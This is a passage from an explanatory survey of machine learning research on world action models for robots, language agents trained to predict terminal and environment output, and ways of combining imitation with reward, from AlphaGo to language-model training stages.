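These robots use world action models. A world model needs a planner or a separate policy to choose actions, whereas a world action model is itself a policy (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026, *From World Models to World Action Models*). It takes an image and an instruction, and learns to predict video so that it can choose better actions.

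### Two networks and one loss

A typical world action model joins a pretrained video generator to a smaller action network. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the 5-billion-parameter generator Wan2.2 and a 1-billion-parameter action network. Both networks process tokens, vectors that each represent an action or a small part of the video. An operation called attention passes information between tokens, and the designer decides which tokens each one can receive information from.

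Each training example contains the current camera frame, eight later frames and the demonstrator's next 32 actions. The system mixes noise into the later frames and the actions, and the networks learn to remove it, as in a flow policy. Training minimises the joint loss L_action + λ · L_video.

In the explicit design, one of two main designs, action tokens can attend to the tokens of future frames. The robot has no future frames when it acts, so it must generate them. It can generate video and actions together, as in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), or generate the video first and then infer the actions that would produce it.

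In the latent design, action tokens can attend only to the current frame, even during training. The video network still learns to predict later frames, but the robot doesn't generate them when it acts. Video prediction is therefore purely an auxiliary task, and it can help only by improving how the video network represents the current frame.

The designs differ greatly in how much computation they need. If removing the noise takes ten steps, a design that generates video and actions together runs both networks ten times. The latent design runs the action network ten times but the video network only once, on a single frame.

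### The case for dropping the future

Yuan and colleagues compared four versions of their model on two sets of simulated tasks. RoboTwin has more than 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, and Libero has 40 tasks for a single arm.

| Version | Video loss in training? | Generates video while acting? | RoboTwin | Libero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM (latent) | Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions together | Yes | Yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
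| Video first, then actions | Yes | Yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Latent, without the video loss | No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Generating the future while acting made little difference to average success, but removing the video loss during training lowered it by 8 points on RoboTwin and 4 on Libero. The version without this loss also started from the pretrained video generator, so the drop shows how much it helped to keep training on video prediction with the robot's own recordings.

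The versions have similar averages, but their success rates differ greatly on individual tasks. Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully in 93.5% of trials, compared with 51% and 53.5% for the versions that generated video. It moved a stapler onto a pad in 70.5% of trials, compared with 83% and 87% for those versions.

Yuan and colleagues also trained the models on 60 hours of demonstrations of a real robot folding towels. Without the video loss, the robot succeeded in 10% of attempts and took the longest. The three versions with the loss did far better. Among them, the one that generated video before choosing its actions succeeded most often, but Fast-WAM finished sooner. π₀.₅, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets, was more successful and faster than all of them. Without that pretraining, it did much worse than the three versions with the video loss.

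Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to choose each chunk of actions, while the version that generated video before acting took 810 milliseconds. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may be useful mainly during training.

Their simulated tests support this conclusion only for familiar conditions. Half of the RoboTwin trials used randomised scenes, but so did 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations. *GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) cites a leaderboard where policies train only on 50 demonstrations per task, all in clean scenes. There, Fast-WAM succeeds in 77.8% of clean trials but only 1.9% of randomised ones. The leaderboard has no comparable version that explicitly predicts the future while acting, so these results do not show that omitting this prediction caused the drop.

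### The same comparison in unfamiliar conditions

*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, September 2026) made the missing comparison. Its two models had the same networks, training data and amount of training, and differed only in whether action tokens could attend to the future-frame tokens.

| Test | Explicit | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar Libero tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
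| Changed conditions | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| Unseen tasks, with no data on them | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| Unseen tasks, shown in action-free video | 69.90% | 5.90% |

The changed conditions come from Libero-Plus, which alters the camera position, lighting, background, object layout, robot's starting pose or wording of the instruction, or adds noise to the image. The gap between the designs was largest for reworded instructions (94.8% against 73.3%) and smallest for new backgrounds (54.7% against 52.0%). The explicit design's advantage therefore does not come only from coping with unfamiliar images.

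For the unseen tasks, the researchers withheld one of Libero's four task groups at a time and trained on the other three. In the last row of the table, the video network also trained on recordings of the withheld tasks, without their actions. The added video raised success by 64 points in the explicit design and by 4 in the latent one. This is probably because the explicit action network has learned to turn predicted changes in a scene into movements, so it can use the video network's new predictions, which the latent action network never receives.

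Action-free video was less useful the more the withheld tasks differed from the training tasks. With this video, the explicit policy succeeded about 95% of the time on new spatial arrangements and new objects, but 58% of the time on new goals and 32% on long tasks.

*Faster-WAM* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) separately found a similar gap on Libero-Plus, with 66.3% for an explicit model and 49.1% for a latent one. The study trained each model with only one random seed, but the gap is less likely to be due to chance in training because both studies found it.

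### One pass over pure noise

The explicit design's advantage might come from the finished video or from something the network computes along the way. To find out which, Zhou and colleagues took a trained explicit model and stopped its video network early. The action network still took all ten steps, reusing the features from the last video pass.

A single pass through the video network was enough, even though the future-frame tokens are still pure random noise at that point and the network has not yet generated any of the future. On one of Libero's four task groups, the single-pass version still beat the latent design by 26 points under changed conditions and by 90 points on unseen tasks shown in video. Running the video network for longer never added more than 1.8 points, and it slightly lowered success under changed conditions.

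The training objective helps to explain why noise can be useful. Let f be the true future frames and z the noise. Flow training teaches the video network to predict f − z from a mixture of the two. On the first pass, the mixture is pure z, which contains no information about f. The prediction with the lowest squared error is then

E[f | current frame, instruction] − z

The first term is the average of all the futures that could plausibly follow. Suppose a robot is about to lift a cup onto a shelf and could take several slightly different paths. The average of the videos of those paths is blurred, but it still shows the cup moving up towards the shelf. The first pass of a well-trained network must therefore predict roughly what will happen. Later passes turn this rough forecast into one sharp video, but the sharpness seems to matter little for choosing actions.

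The action network uses the video network's internal features, not its output. The video network computes these features from the current frame and the instruction, using noise tokens as slots for its forecast. These tokens have to resemble its pretraining inputs. When Zhou and colleagues trained models with zeros in place of the noise, success on unseen tasks shown in video fell from 97.2% to 9.8%. With learned vectors, it was 10.6%, so extra tokens alone do not explain the benefit.

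Their own system, Simple-WAM, always uses a single pass over noise, and half of its training examples for the video network start from pure noise. It scored 79.5% under changed conditions, compared with 67.7% for the explicit model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar image can corrupt a generated video but not pure noise. Simple-WAM took 75 milliseconds per chunk of actions, while the explicit model took 287 and the latent one took 62.

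The pattern was similar on a real two-armed robot. The scores below give partial credit for unfinished tasks and come from 30 trials per task.

| Test on the real robot | Explicit | Latent | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 87.0 | 87.6 | 85.3 |
| New lighting, layout or background | 68.3 | 25.2 | 69.2 |
| 50 demonstrations per task instead of 200 | 66.7 | 37.2 | 69.6 |
| Unseen task, shown in action-free video | 68.9 | 10.0 | 87.8 |

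Zhao and colleagues also built a one-pass model, which scored 73.6% on Libero-Plus. When they retrained it without the future slots, it scored 51.0%. The more recent *iWAM* (2026) also runs its video model once per decision.

### Do accurate predictions cause success?

When a policy generates video, researchers can also compare each prediction with what the camera later records. Sidorov and colleagues did this for GreenWAM on all 50 RoboTwin tasks, after training it only on clean scenes. In randomised scenes, the policy succeeded in 85% of the episodes with the most accurate predictions and 27% of those with the least accurate. In clean scenes, success stayed between 86% and 96%, except in the 6% of episodes with the largest errors.

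This correlation does not show that accurate predictions cause success, because failure might cause the errors. A robot that has dropped an object may enter situations that are hard to predict. Sidorov and colleagues checked for this by measuring errors only in the first 100 steps. Randomised episodes with accurate early predictions still succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones, so errors caused by failure cannot fully explain the correlation.

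The scene itself could also affect both. Suppose half the scenes are easy and half are hard. In easy scenes, predictions are accurate 90% of the time and the robot succeeds 85% of the time. In hard scenes, the figures are 10% and 25%. Within each type of scene, accuracy has no effect on success. The success rate after an accurate prediction is nevertheless

0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 25% = 79%

and after an inaccurate one it is 31%. This gap is nearly as large as GreenWAM's, although better predictions would not help this robot at all.

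Sidorov and colleagues also reviewed 20 failures in each setting. In 19 of the 20 failures in the clean setting, the policy correctly predicted the outcome of its own mistake, such as stacking blocks in the wrong order, so accurate prediction is not enough for success. In 13 of the 20 failures in randomised scenes, the policy misperceived the scene. For example, it grasped the wrong object and predicted that it would do so. Such an error could spoil both the predicted video and the actions without one causing the other.

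A causal test has to change the prediction while keeping the scene and the policy the same. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two explicit policies in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*. Mixing up to 50% noise into the predicted future changed the actions by less than 1% and barely affected success, but reversing the order of its two parts reduced success by 6–11% on familiar tasks and 24–32% under changed conditions. These policies therefore use the predicted future when they act, but they depend more on the order of events than on visual detail.

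A policy trained without such an input may learn to work without it, so even this test does not show that every policy needs one. In *EWAM* (2026), blocking access to video features in the middle layers of a finished policy cut success to 0.25%. In a separate comparison, a model trained from the start without that access reached 78%, compared with 83% for one that had it.

### Which claim each experiment supports

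Predicting video in training and using a forecast while acting can both help. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) tested the two separately in a policy that predicts V-JEPA 2 features instead of video. The table compares its results with those of the other controlled studies. Each number is the change in success rate, in percentage points, from removing one component.

| Removed component | Study | Familiar tasks | Changed conditions |
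|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss in training | Yuan and colleagues | −8.0 on RoboTwin, −4.1 on Libero | Not tested |
| Prediction loss in training | *PLaW-VLA* | −1.1 | −5.1 |
| Prediction loss in training | Tang and colleagues | Success rose | −3.3 |
| Action network's access to the future | Zhou and colleagues | −0.9 | −14.0 |
| Action network's access to the future | *PLaW-VLA* | −0.6 | −2.9 |
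| Action network's access to the future | Tang and colleagues | +2.3 and +4.0 | −16.1 and −14.9 |

Fast-WAM supports the claim that learning to predict video improves a policy even if the robot never generates video. The benefit doesn't always appear on familiar tasks, where Tang and colleagues got their best results by training on actions alone. They used a different base model and different tasks, which may explain the disagreement.

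The experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues support a different claim, that a robot in unfamiliar conditions benefits from a forecast while it acts. The one-pass results suggest that the robot need not turn this forecast into a finished video. GreenWAM's correlation is compatible with both claims but does not establish either. However, Sidorov and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of training methods. Using a tenth of the training examples for additional kinds of video prediction raised success in randomised scenes by 8 points and had no significant effect in clean ones. Both versions generated video while acting, so this gain came from training.

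Zhou and colleagues used a 5-billion-parameter video generator without pretraining it on large robot datasets. They leave open whether larger or more extensively pretrained models would still need the forecast.

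## Does predicting the environment make language agents act better?

Language agents can also learn to predict what follows their actions, but as text instead of video. These agents are language models that act by writing commands, for instance in a computer's terminal, and receive the results as text. Every training record already contains these results, so teaching the model to predict them takes little extra effort. In 2025 and 2026, several groups found that this training produced more successful agents. An audit in September 2026 found that most of the benefit can remain even when the model learns to predict the wrong things.

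### What reward leaves out of the record

Suppose an agent must repair a program that fails its tests. It writes a command to run the tests, and the terminal returns an error about a missing file. The agent lists the folder's contents, the terminal returns the list, and so on. The record of one attempt is therefore

task, command 1, output 1, command 2, output 2, …

Most agents also write out some reasoning before each command, and training treats this as part of the command.

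Many of these agents train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then raises the probability of everything the agent wrote in attempts that scored above average and lowers it for those that scored below.

If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. GRPO subtracts the average from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, so every token the agent wrote gets a weight of 2.65 in a successful attempt and −0.38 in a failed one. If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, all attempts fail in 44% of groups of 16.

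The terminal's output gets no weight in any attempt, because the agent did not choose it. The model reads the output before writing its next command, but the loss does not measure how well it could have predicted that output.

### Adding a loss on the terminal's output

At Microsoft, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (May 2026), in *ECHO*, added this missing term:

L = L_GRPO + λ · L_env, where L_env = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | everything before xₜ)

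The sum covers the tokens of terminal output, and N is the number of tokens the agent received from its environment during the attempt. The researchers left out automatic warnings about badly formatted commands, which the model memorised within about 60 training steps. GRPO already passes the whole record through the model, so the extra loss needs no new attempts or second pass. Failed attempts also provide prediction targets. If an agent deletes a folder and then tries to list its contents, the model can predict the error only if it has kept track of the deletion.

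The main test was TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 difficult terminal tasks, with five attempts at each. The models have 8 or 14 billion parameters.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57% | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on demonstrations | 5.62% | 7.64% | 7.87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.27% | 5.17% | 10.79% |

These small research models succeed far less often than the leading systems. In 445 attempts, ECHO raised the number of successes from 12 to 23 for the 8B model, from 34 to 35 for the version trained on demonstrations, and from 23 to 48 for the 14B model. Each success rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so only the 14B gain is convincing. But on 100 easier tasks that resembled the training tasks, ECHO beat GRPO by 5 to 10 percentage points from every starting model.

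Shrivastava and colleagues tried values of the weight λ from 0.001 to 0.2 and found that 0.01 to 0.05 helped. Smaller weights had too little effect, and at 0.1 the agent stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, training could produce agents that kept generating predictable but useless output. The loss does not directly reward a command for having a predictable result, so this behavior probably arises because prediction and action share parameters.

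ECHO also provided some of the benefit of demonstrations. The demonstration-trained model in the table had learned from about 15,000 recordings of a stronger model before reinforcement learning. GRPO then brought it to 63.5% on the 100 easier tasks, while the plain 8B model reached 63.7% with ECHO and no demonstrations. On TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO closed half of the gap to the demonstration-trained model. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that predicting output makes a model familiar with terminals, while demonstrations also teach strategy, such as which command to try first.

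In a further experiment, an ECHO model continued training on prediction alone, without the reward. Success rose by up to 10 points on a set of Python tasks and 5 on another set, once attempts with malformed commands were discarded, but it fell by 4 on a third. These are the best results for each set, so the gains look somewhat larger than a designer could expect.

ECHO models became better at prediction. On a larger model's attempts, the 8B model's average loss per output token fell from 0.29 to 0.07 on familiar tasks and from 0.46 to 0.32 on less familiar ones. GRPO alone raised success but hardly changed this loss. Prediction and action both improved under ECHO, but this does not establish that one caused the other.

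### Learning from consequences without a reward

Some environments provide no usable reward. A website may accept a form without indicating whether the agent filled it in correctly. For such cases, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, which first appeared in October 2025, start from expert demonstrations. At each step of a demonstration, the model proposes several other actions, tries them and records what happens. The researchers use these records in two ways:

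- **Implicit world modelling.** The model learns to predict the result of each action, and then clones the expert.
- **Self-reflection.** The model compares the results and explains in writing why the expert's action was better. It then learns to produce both the explanation and the expert's action.

The table gives success rates for an 8-billion-parameter model in four of the eight environments they tested.

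| Environment | Cloning only | Implicit world modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| WebShop (a simulated online shop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both methods beat cloning in all eight environments with each of three models, using the same number of training steps. The advantage remained after further training with GRPO in the three environments where this was tested. On WebShop, training with an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to outperform cloning with all of them.

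The results of the actions seem to matter for self-reflection. When the model explained the expert's choices without trying any alternatives, success on WebShop fell to 25.0%, well below plain cloning. This comparison doesn't test whether a model that predicts results needs those results to be correct.

### Training on the wrong observations

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 20,000 recorded steps from ALFWorld. For each step, the model received the situation and the action, reasoned in writing, and predicted the next observation. It earned a reward of 1 if the prediction was similar enough to a target, and 0 otherwise. They trained the model with GRPO on this exercise alone, then tested it on household tasks.

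In one version, the prediction target was the true next observation. In another, it was a real observation from a different step. In a third, the reward was decided by a coin flip, regardless of the prediction.

| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one try | Solved at least once in 64 tries | Success in one try, no list of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.48% | 56.2% | 0.02% |
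| True targets | 57.0% | 37.30% | 83.9% | 8.95% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3% | 34.55% | 83.2% | 14.52% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8% | 30.41% | 87.2% | 14.34% |

Training on mismatched targets instead of true ones cut prediction accuracy by more than half but kept 89% of the gain in single-try success. Coin-flip targets kept 73%. When the agent had to compose each command itself instead of choosing from a list of possible actions as usual (last column), true targets produced the worst of the three trained agents.

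The agents' behaviour suggests that the gain came from better habits in choosing actions. Of the untrained model's steps, 63% were commands that the simulator could not carry out and 25% were part of repetitive loops. After training, these figures were 14–20% and 2–3%, whichever reward the model had received. The trained agents also compared alternative actions more often before choosing. Practice at reasoning about actions may be enough to build these habits, although the audit does not show how random rewards could do so.

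The scores still mattered. When Che and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the model's predictions for the same step, the success rate on a single try fell from 37.30% to 28.43% with true targets and from 34.55% to 31.72% with mismatched ones. In the mismatched case, shuffling also raised prediction accuracy by 22 points, so an agent can predict more accurately while succeeding less often.

### Why the audit does not settle the case of ECHO

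The audit and ECHO train the model on different text. In the audit, the model learns from text it wrote, and one score adjusts both the reasoning and the prediction. This can improve how the model reasons, whatever the target is. The audit also covered self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the model sees the target and guides the model's written prediction token by token. Training on mismatched targets again produced most of the gain, with 26.69% success compared with 29.29% for matched targets. ECHO applies its extra loss directly to the terminal's output, without having the agent write a prediction, so a mismatched observation would enter the training data word for word.

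The comparisons also use different baselines. Che and colleagues compared their trained agents with an untrained model that often failed to write a valid command. Shrivastava and colleagues compared ECHO with GRPO, which gave the agent the same amount of practice on real tasks.

Still, some of ECHO's gain could come from better habits. For the 8B model, it cut the share of attempts that ran out of time from 19.8% to 9.0%, much as the audit's agents stopped looping. Such habits are a less likely explanation for the 14B model, which succeeded twice as often with ECHO despite running out of time slightly more often. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run the mismatched-output control that would have separated the two explanations.

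Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did include such a control when they tested a closely related method in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*. Their method also adds a direct loss on observed text during reinforcement learning. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and averaged the results of three training runs.

| Extra training target | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO only) | 70.0% | 60.6% |
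| True observations | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Observations paired with the wrong actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Random tokens | 69.8% | 60.8% |

Here the wrong pairings kept only 28% of the gain on ALFWorld and 8% on WebShop. Correct consequences therefore appear to matter a great deal for a direct loss. This is the best available evidence for ECHO's explanation, but it comes from one small model and a different loss.

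### Noise in the targets

Lu and colleagues changed the loss because much of what an environment returns is unpredictable. A shop's web page contains product numbers that no model could guess from the agent's last click. If the model gives a token probability p, the usual loss, −log p, pushes the token's score up with strength 1 − p. They used 1 − p as the loss instead, for which the strength is

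p(1 − p)

When a token's probability p is 0.01, the usual loss pushes it up with strength 0.99 and the new loss with strength of about 0.01, so the new loss largely ignores tokens that look like noise. Lu and colleagues also stopped training on any token once its probability exceeded 0.2, and reduced the weight of the whole term as the agent began to succeed.

When Lu and colleagues restored the usual loss, success fell to 68.5% on ALFWorld and 57.2% on WebShop, below GRPO alone. ECHO improved its agents with the same loss. The difference may come from the loss's weight, which is close to 1 in Lu and colleagues' method when most attempts fail, but 0.05 in ECHO. *TAPO* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also used the usual loss on WebShop, but in separate updates at fixed intervals between the reinforcement learning updates. Success rose from 56.8% to 66.2% with a model of the same size. Noisy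 targets therefore seem to do harm mainly when they take up too much of the training.

Prediction helped most when the agent rarely earned a reward. On WebShop, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rarely earned a reward under GRPO and reached 4.0%, while the same model reached 62.2% with the method of Lu and colleagues. The extra prediction loss improved the model until it began to succeed, and GRPO could then learn from those successes. Lu and colleagues did not repeat the control with wrong pairings on this model, so correct observations may not fully explain the gain.

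### Predicting output before reinforcement learning

Designers usually fine-tune an agent on demonstrations before reinforcement learning, and they normally don't train it to predict the terminal's output at this stage either. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 50,000 terminal recordings, training some to predict only the commands and others to predict both the commands and the output. Output made up about 45% of the tokens.

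The extra targets brought no benefit at first. On TerminalBench-2.0, models trained on both commands and the extra targets succeeded in 4.4% of single tries with 4 billion parameters and 7.9% with 8 billion, compared with 4.5% and 9.2% for models trained on commands alone. The models trained on both scored higher only after reinforcement learning.

| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4B, one try | 4B, 16 tries | 8B, one try | 8B, 16 tries |
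|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands only, then GRPO | 5.6% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
| Commands and output, then GRPO | 7.2% | 19.1% | 11.0% | 27.0% |
| Commands only, then ECHO | 5.9% | 18.0% | 9.6% | 25.8% |
| Commands and output, then ECHO | 5.9% | 20.2% | 11.4% | 24.7% |

Predicting output during fine-tuning helped the smaller model throughout. The larger model became less reliable in a single try but solved more tasks when given 16 tries. ECHO's results were mixed and fell far short of the doubling that Shrivastava and colleagues reported for models that hadn't been trained on demonstrations. Their demonstration-trained model gained only one success on the same benchmark. ECHO may therefore add little on hard tasks once a model has learned from demonstrations.

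Zhang, Makhija and colleagues traced the effect to the model's ability to predict output. Training on commands alone left this ability worse than before any fine-tuning, while training on both commands and output preserved it. The two objectives neither conflicted nor helped each other directly, since their gradients were nearly at right angles within 20 steps. After GRPO, the agent trained on both varied more in the later parts of its commands, such as options and file paths. That variety gives repeated attempts more chances to find a command that works, but making the commands-only agent equally random did not close the gap.

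Pairing commands with output from other recordings reduced the 8B model's single-try success from 7.9% to 3.7%, while unrelated computer logs left it at 7.9%. Plausible but wrong output is apparently more harmful than text obviously unrelated to the command. But these figures are from before reinforcement learning, when correct output had not yet improved the agent either.

### Letting the agent choose what to predict

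Even a correct observation may omit what the agent needs to know. If an agent in ALFWorld picks up an apple, the next observation confirms that it is holding the apple, but not that it must go to the microwave to heat it. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, build targets around such gaps:

1. Before acting, the model writes down three things it believes about the environment and three questions that could affect its choice.
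2. A search finds relevant steps in other recorded attempts.
3. A larger model uses this evidence to correct the beliefs and answer the questions.
4. The agent's model learns to produce the resulting text from the current situation.

They compared this with implicit world modelling, the prediction method from *Early Experience*. They then trained each model with behaviour cloning on only 32 demonstrations, followed by GRPO. The table shows average success over three runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

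| First stage of training | ALFWorld before GRPO | ALFWorld after GRPO | WebShop before GRPO | WebShop after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 74.0% | 4.2% | 59.4% |
| Predict the next observation | 3.1% | 76.8% | 2.1% | 67.2% |
| Agent-chosen targets | 24.7% | 83.1% | 10.7% | 73.4% |

Predicting the next observation made the agent worse before GRPO but better after it, similar to the delayed benefit in the terminal experiments. Agent-chosen targets helped both before and after GRPO. Next-observation prediction helped immediately in *Early Experience*, where the models cloned many more demonstrations after the prediction training.

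Part of this advantage comes from combining evidence across attempts. When the larger model wrote a general lesson from the same evidence, without the agent's beliefs and questions, success before GRPO was 20.8% on ALFWorld and 6.2% on WebShop. The agent's questions therefore account for less than a third of the gain on ALFWorld but more than two thirds on WebShop. The method kept its advantage over next-observation prediction when a 7-billion-parameter agent wrote its own targets, so it does not need a larger model's help.

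## How are these signals combined with reward?

Suppose a task takes ten steps, each with four possible actions, and only one sequence earns the reward. An agent that acts at random succeeds once in 4¹⁰ attempts, or about once in a million. A clone that picks the right action 80% of the time at each step succeeds in 0.8¹⁰ of its attempts, or about one in nine. If GRPO compares attempts in groups of 16, 84% of the clone's groups contain at least one success. The random agent would need about 65,000 groups to find one.

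Training on reward can then improve the clone. If practice raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. In a task with several solutions, the clone may also find a shorter one than the demonstrator's, which a cloning loss would penalize. On a real robot, a good start also matters for safety, because early random exploration can be dangerous (Nair, 2022, *Scalable Robot Learning*).

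| Combination | What happens in training | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation first, reward second | Reinforcement learning starts from a cloned policy | The agent never finds a reward |
| Demonstrations in the replay buffer | The agent keeps training on demonstrations alongside its own attempts | It misjudges good actions because it has rarely seen them succeed |
| Imitation penalty | The agent loses points for departing from the cloned policy | It forgets imitated skills |
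| Reward learned from comparisons | People choose the better of two results, and a network learns to score results accordingly | Nobody can write the reward as a formula |

### What human games gave AlphaGo

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned first from imitation and then from reward. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from human games to predict the human's move, which it did correctly 57.0% of the time. They then trained a copy of this network by playing it against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The trained copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

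Before each move, the complete program also searched through possible continuations. The weaker imitation network was better at suggesting moves for this search. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The stronger network, trained with reinforcement learning, was more useful for training the value function.

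AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from random play and trained one network to predict both the search's choices and the winner. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result, v is the predicted result, π is the share of the search devoted to each move, and p is the network's probability for that move. The last term is a cloning loss with the search as the demonstrator. As the network improves, the search also improves and provides better moves to copy.

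For comparison, the researchers trained an identical network on human games. It played better at first and remained better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught network surpassed it in play within 24 hours. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That score overstates the effect of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. AlphaGo Master, which had a similar design but used human games and hand-designed inputs, lost 89–11 to a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days.

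Go is unusually well suited to learning from scratch because every game has a winner. Even two players moving at random produce useful rewards, whereas a cup robot that moves at random may fail every time.

### Minecraft and the imitation penalty

Baker and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach their Minecraft agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. The agents earned a reward for each item needed along the way. The table shows how far they got from different starting points.

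| Starting policy | Penalty for departing from it? | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | No | Almost no reward; never collected logs reliably |
| Clone of the online videos | Yes | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but did not smelt iron |
| The same clone, trained further on videos of early play | Yes | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| The same clone, trained further on videos of early play | No | Stopped at logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

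The best agent collected diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, compared with 15% for human players given the same goal, but the humans made the pickaxe more often, in 12% of episodes. Training took about 1.3 million episodes, or 25 years of play.

The last row is an example of forgetting. While the agent is learning to chop trees, its knowledge of how to make a pickaxe earns nothing, and the updates can erase that knowledge before it becomes useful. An imitation penalty limits this. A common form of the objective is

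maximise expected return − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the clone and β sets the strength of the penalty. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, give the solution as

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(A(s, a)/β)

The advantage A is the amount by which an action's expected return exceeds the average for that situation. Suppose the clone chooses action X 90% of the time and Y 10%, but Y's expected return is higher by 1. The new policy chooses Y 23% of the time with β = 1 and 86% of the time with β = 0.25. The penalty therefore preserves the demonstrator's bad habits as well as useful skills. If the clone never chooses Y, the formula gives Y a probability of zero, however large its advantage.

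### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

Many robots learn a Q-function, which estimates the return from taking a given action and continuing from there. After cloning, the policy is competent but the Q-function is untrained, so it may overestimate the return from a bad action and shift the policy towards it. This may explain why, in *Real World Robot Learning* (Singh, 2021), a cloned policy's success rate fell to zero at the start of reinforcement learning and took many attempts to recover.

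Putting demonstrations in the replay buffer gives the Q-function examples of success from the start. In *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026) tested IBRL, an existing method that chooses at each step between the actions of a behavior-cloned policy and a new policy. A real robot using IBRL inserted a peg in 95% of trials with demonstrations in the buffer and in none without them.

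Their own method, Q2RL, can do without the demonstrations. It first runs the clone to estimate the value V of each situation. It then assumes that the clone's choices follow the exponential formula from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which gives

Q(s, a) = V(s) + α[log π₀(a | s) + H(π₀)]

where H is the entropy of the clone's choices and α is the temperature. Actions that the clone favours therefore get higher values. During practice, the clone and a new policy each propose an action, and the robot executes the one with the higher estimated value. A small imitation loss also keeps the new policy close to the clone.

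The behavior-cloned policies had learned from 50 to 100 demonstrations per task. The table shows success over 20 trials after up to two and a half hours of training on the robot.

| Task | Clone | IBRL | Q2RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Pick up a pipe and fit it into a joint | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| Move two parts from bins to a tray | 35% | 0% | 70% |

Dodeja and colleagues report results from the best version saved during each run, so their figures are somewhat optimistic, but the improvement on the pipe task is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. In the last task, the clone had succeeded 95% of the time with one part in each bin, but two parts were in new positions for the test. The trained robot used the clone to move between bins and the new policy to grasp the relocated parts. A person still had to signal each success and reset the scene.

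Such gains are not guaranteed. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a chess-playing robot, training on the robot's own attempts did not clearly improve on behavior cloning. Using reinforcement learning to add small corrections to the cloned policy's movements did not raise the success rate in any of four runs.

Reinforcement learning can also improve a robot's behavior without raising its success rate. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) describes a robot trained by behavior cloning that rotated its hand before closing a drawer, a needless movement copied from human operators. After reinforcement learning in simulation, it pushed the drawer directly. Both versions succeeded in 8 of 10 trials.

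### The stages of a language model

Training a current language model combines the same signals, usually in roughly this order:

| Stage | Training signal | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The next token in a vast collection of text | Language, facts and general patterns of reasoning |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Chosen answers by people or stronger models | Answering in the desired form |
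| Reinforcement learning from human judgements | A score from a model trained on people's comparisons | Qualities such as clarity and tone |
| Reinforcement learning from checkable outcomes | A correct answer or a program that passes its tests | Reliable mathematics, programming and tool use |

The first two stages minimise the same loss, −log p for each token, on different text. Fine-tuning is behavioural cloning with tokens as actions.

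The third stage needs a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Training then fits

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

This is the formula for the driver with two routes, using scores instead of rewards. Training then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring outputs, usually with a penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model.

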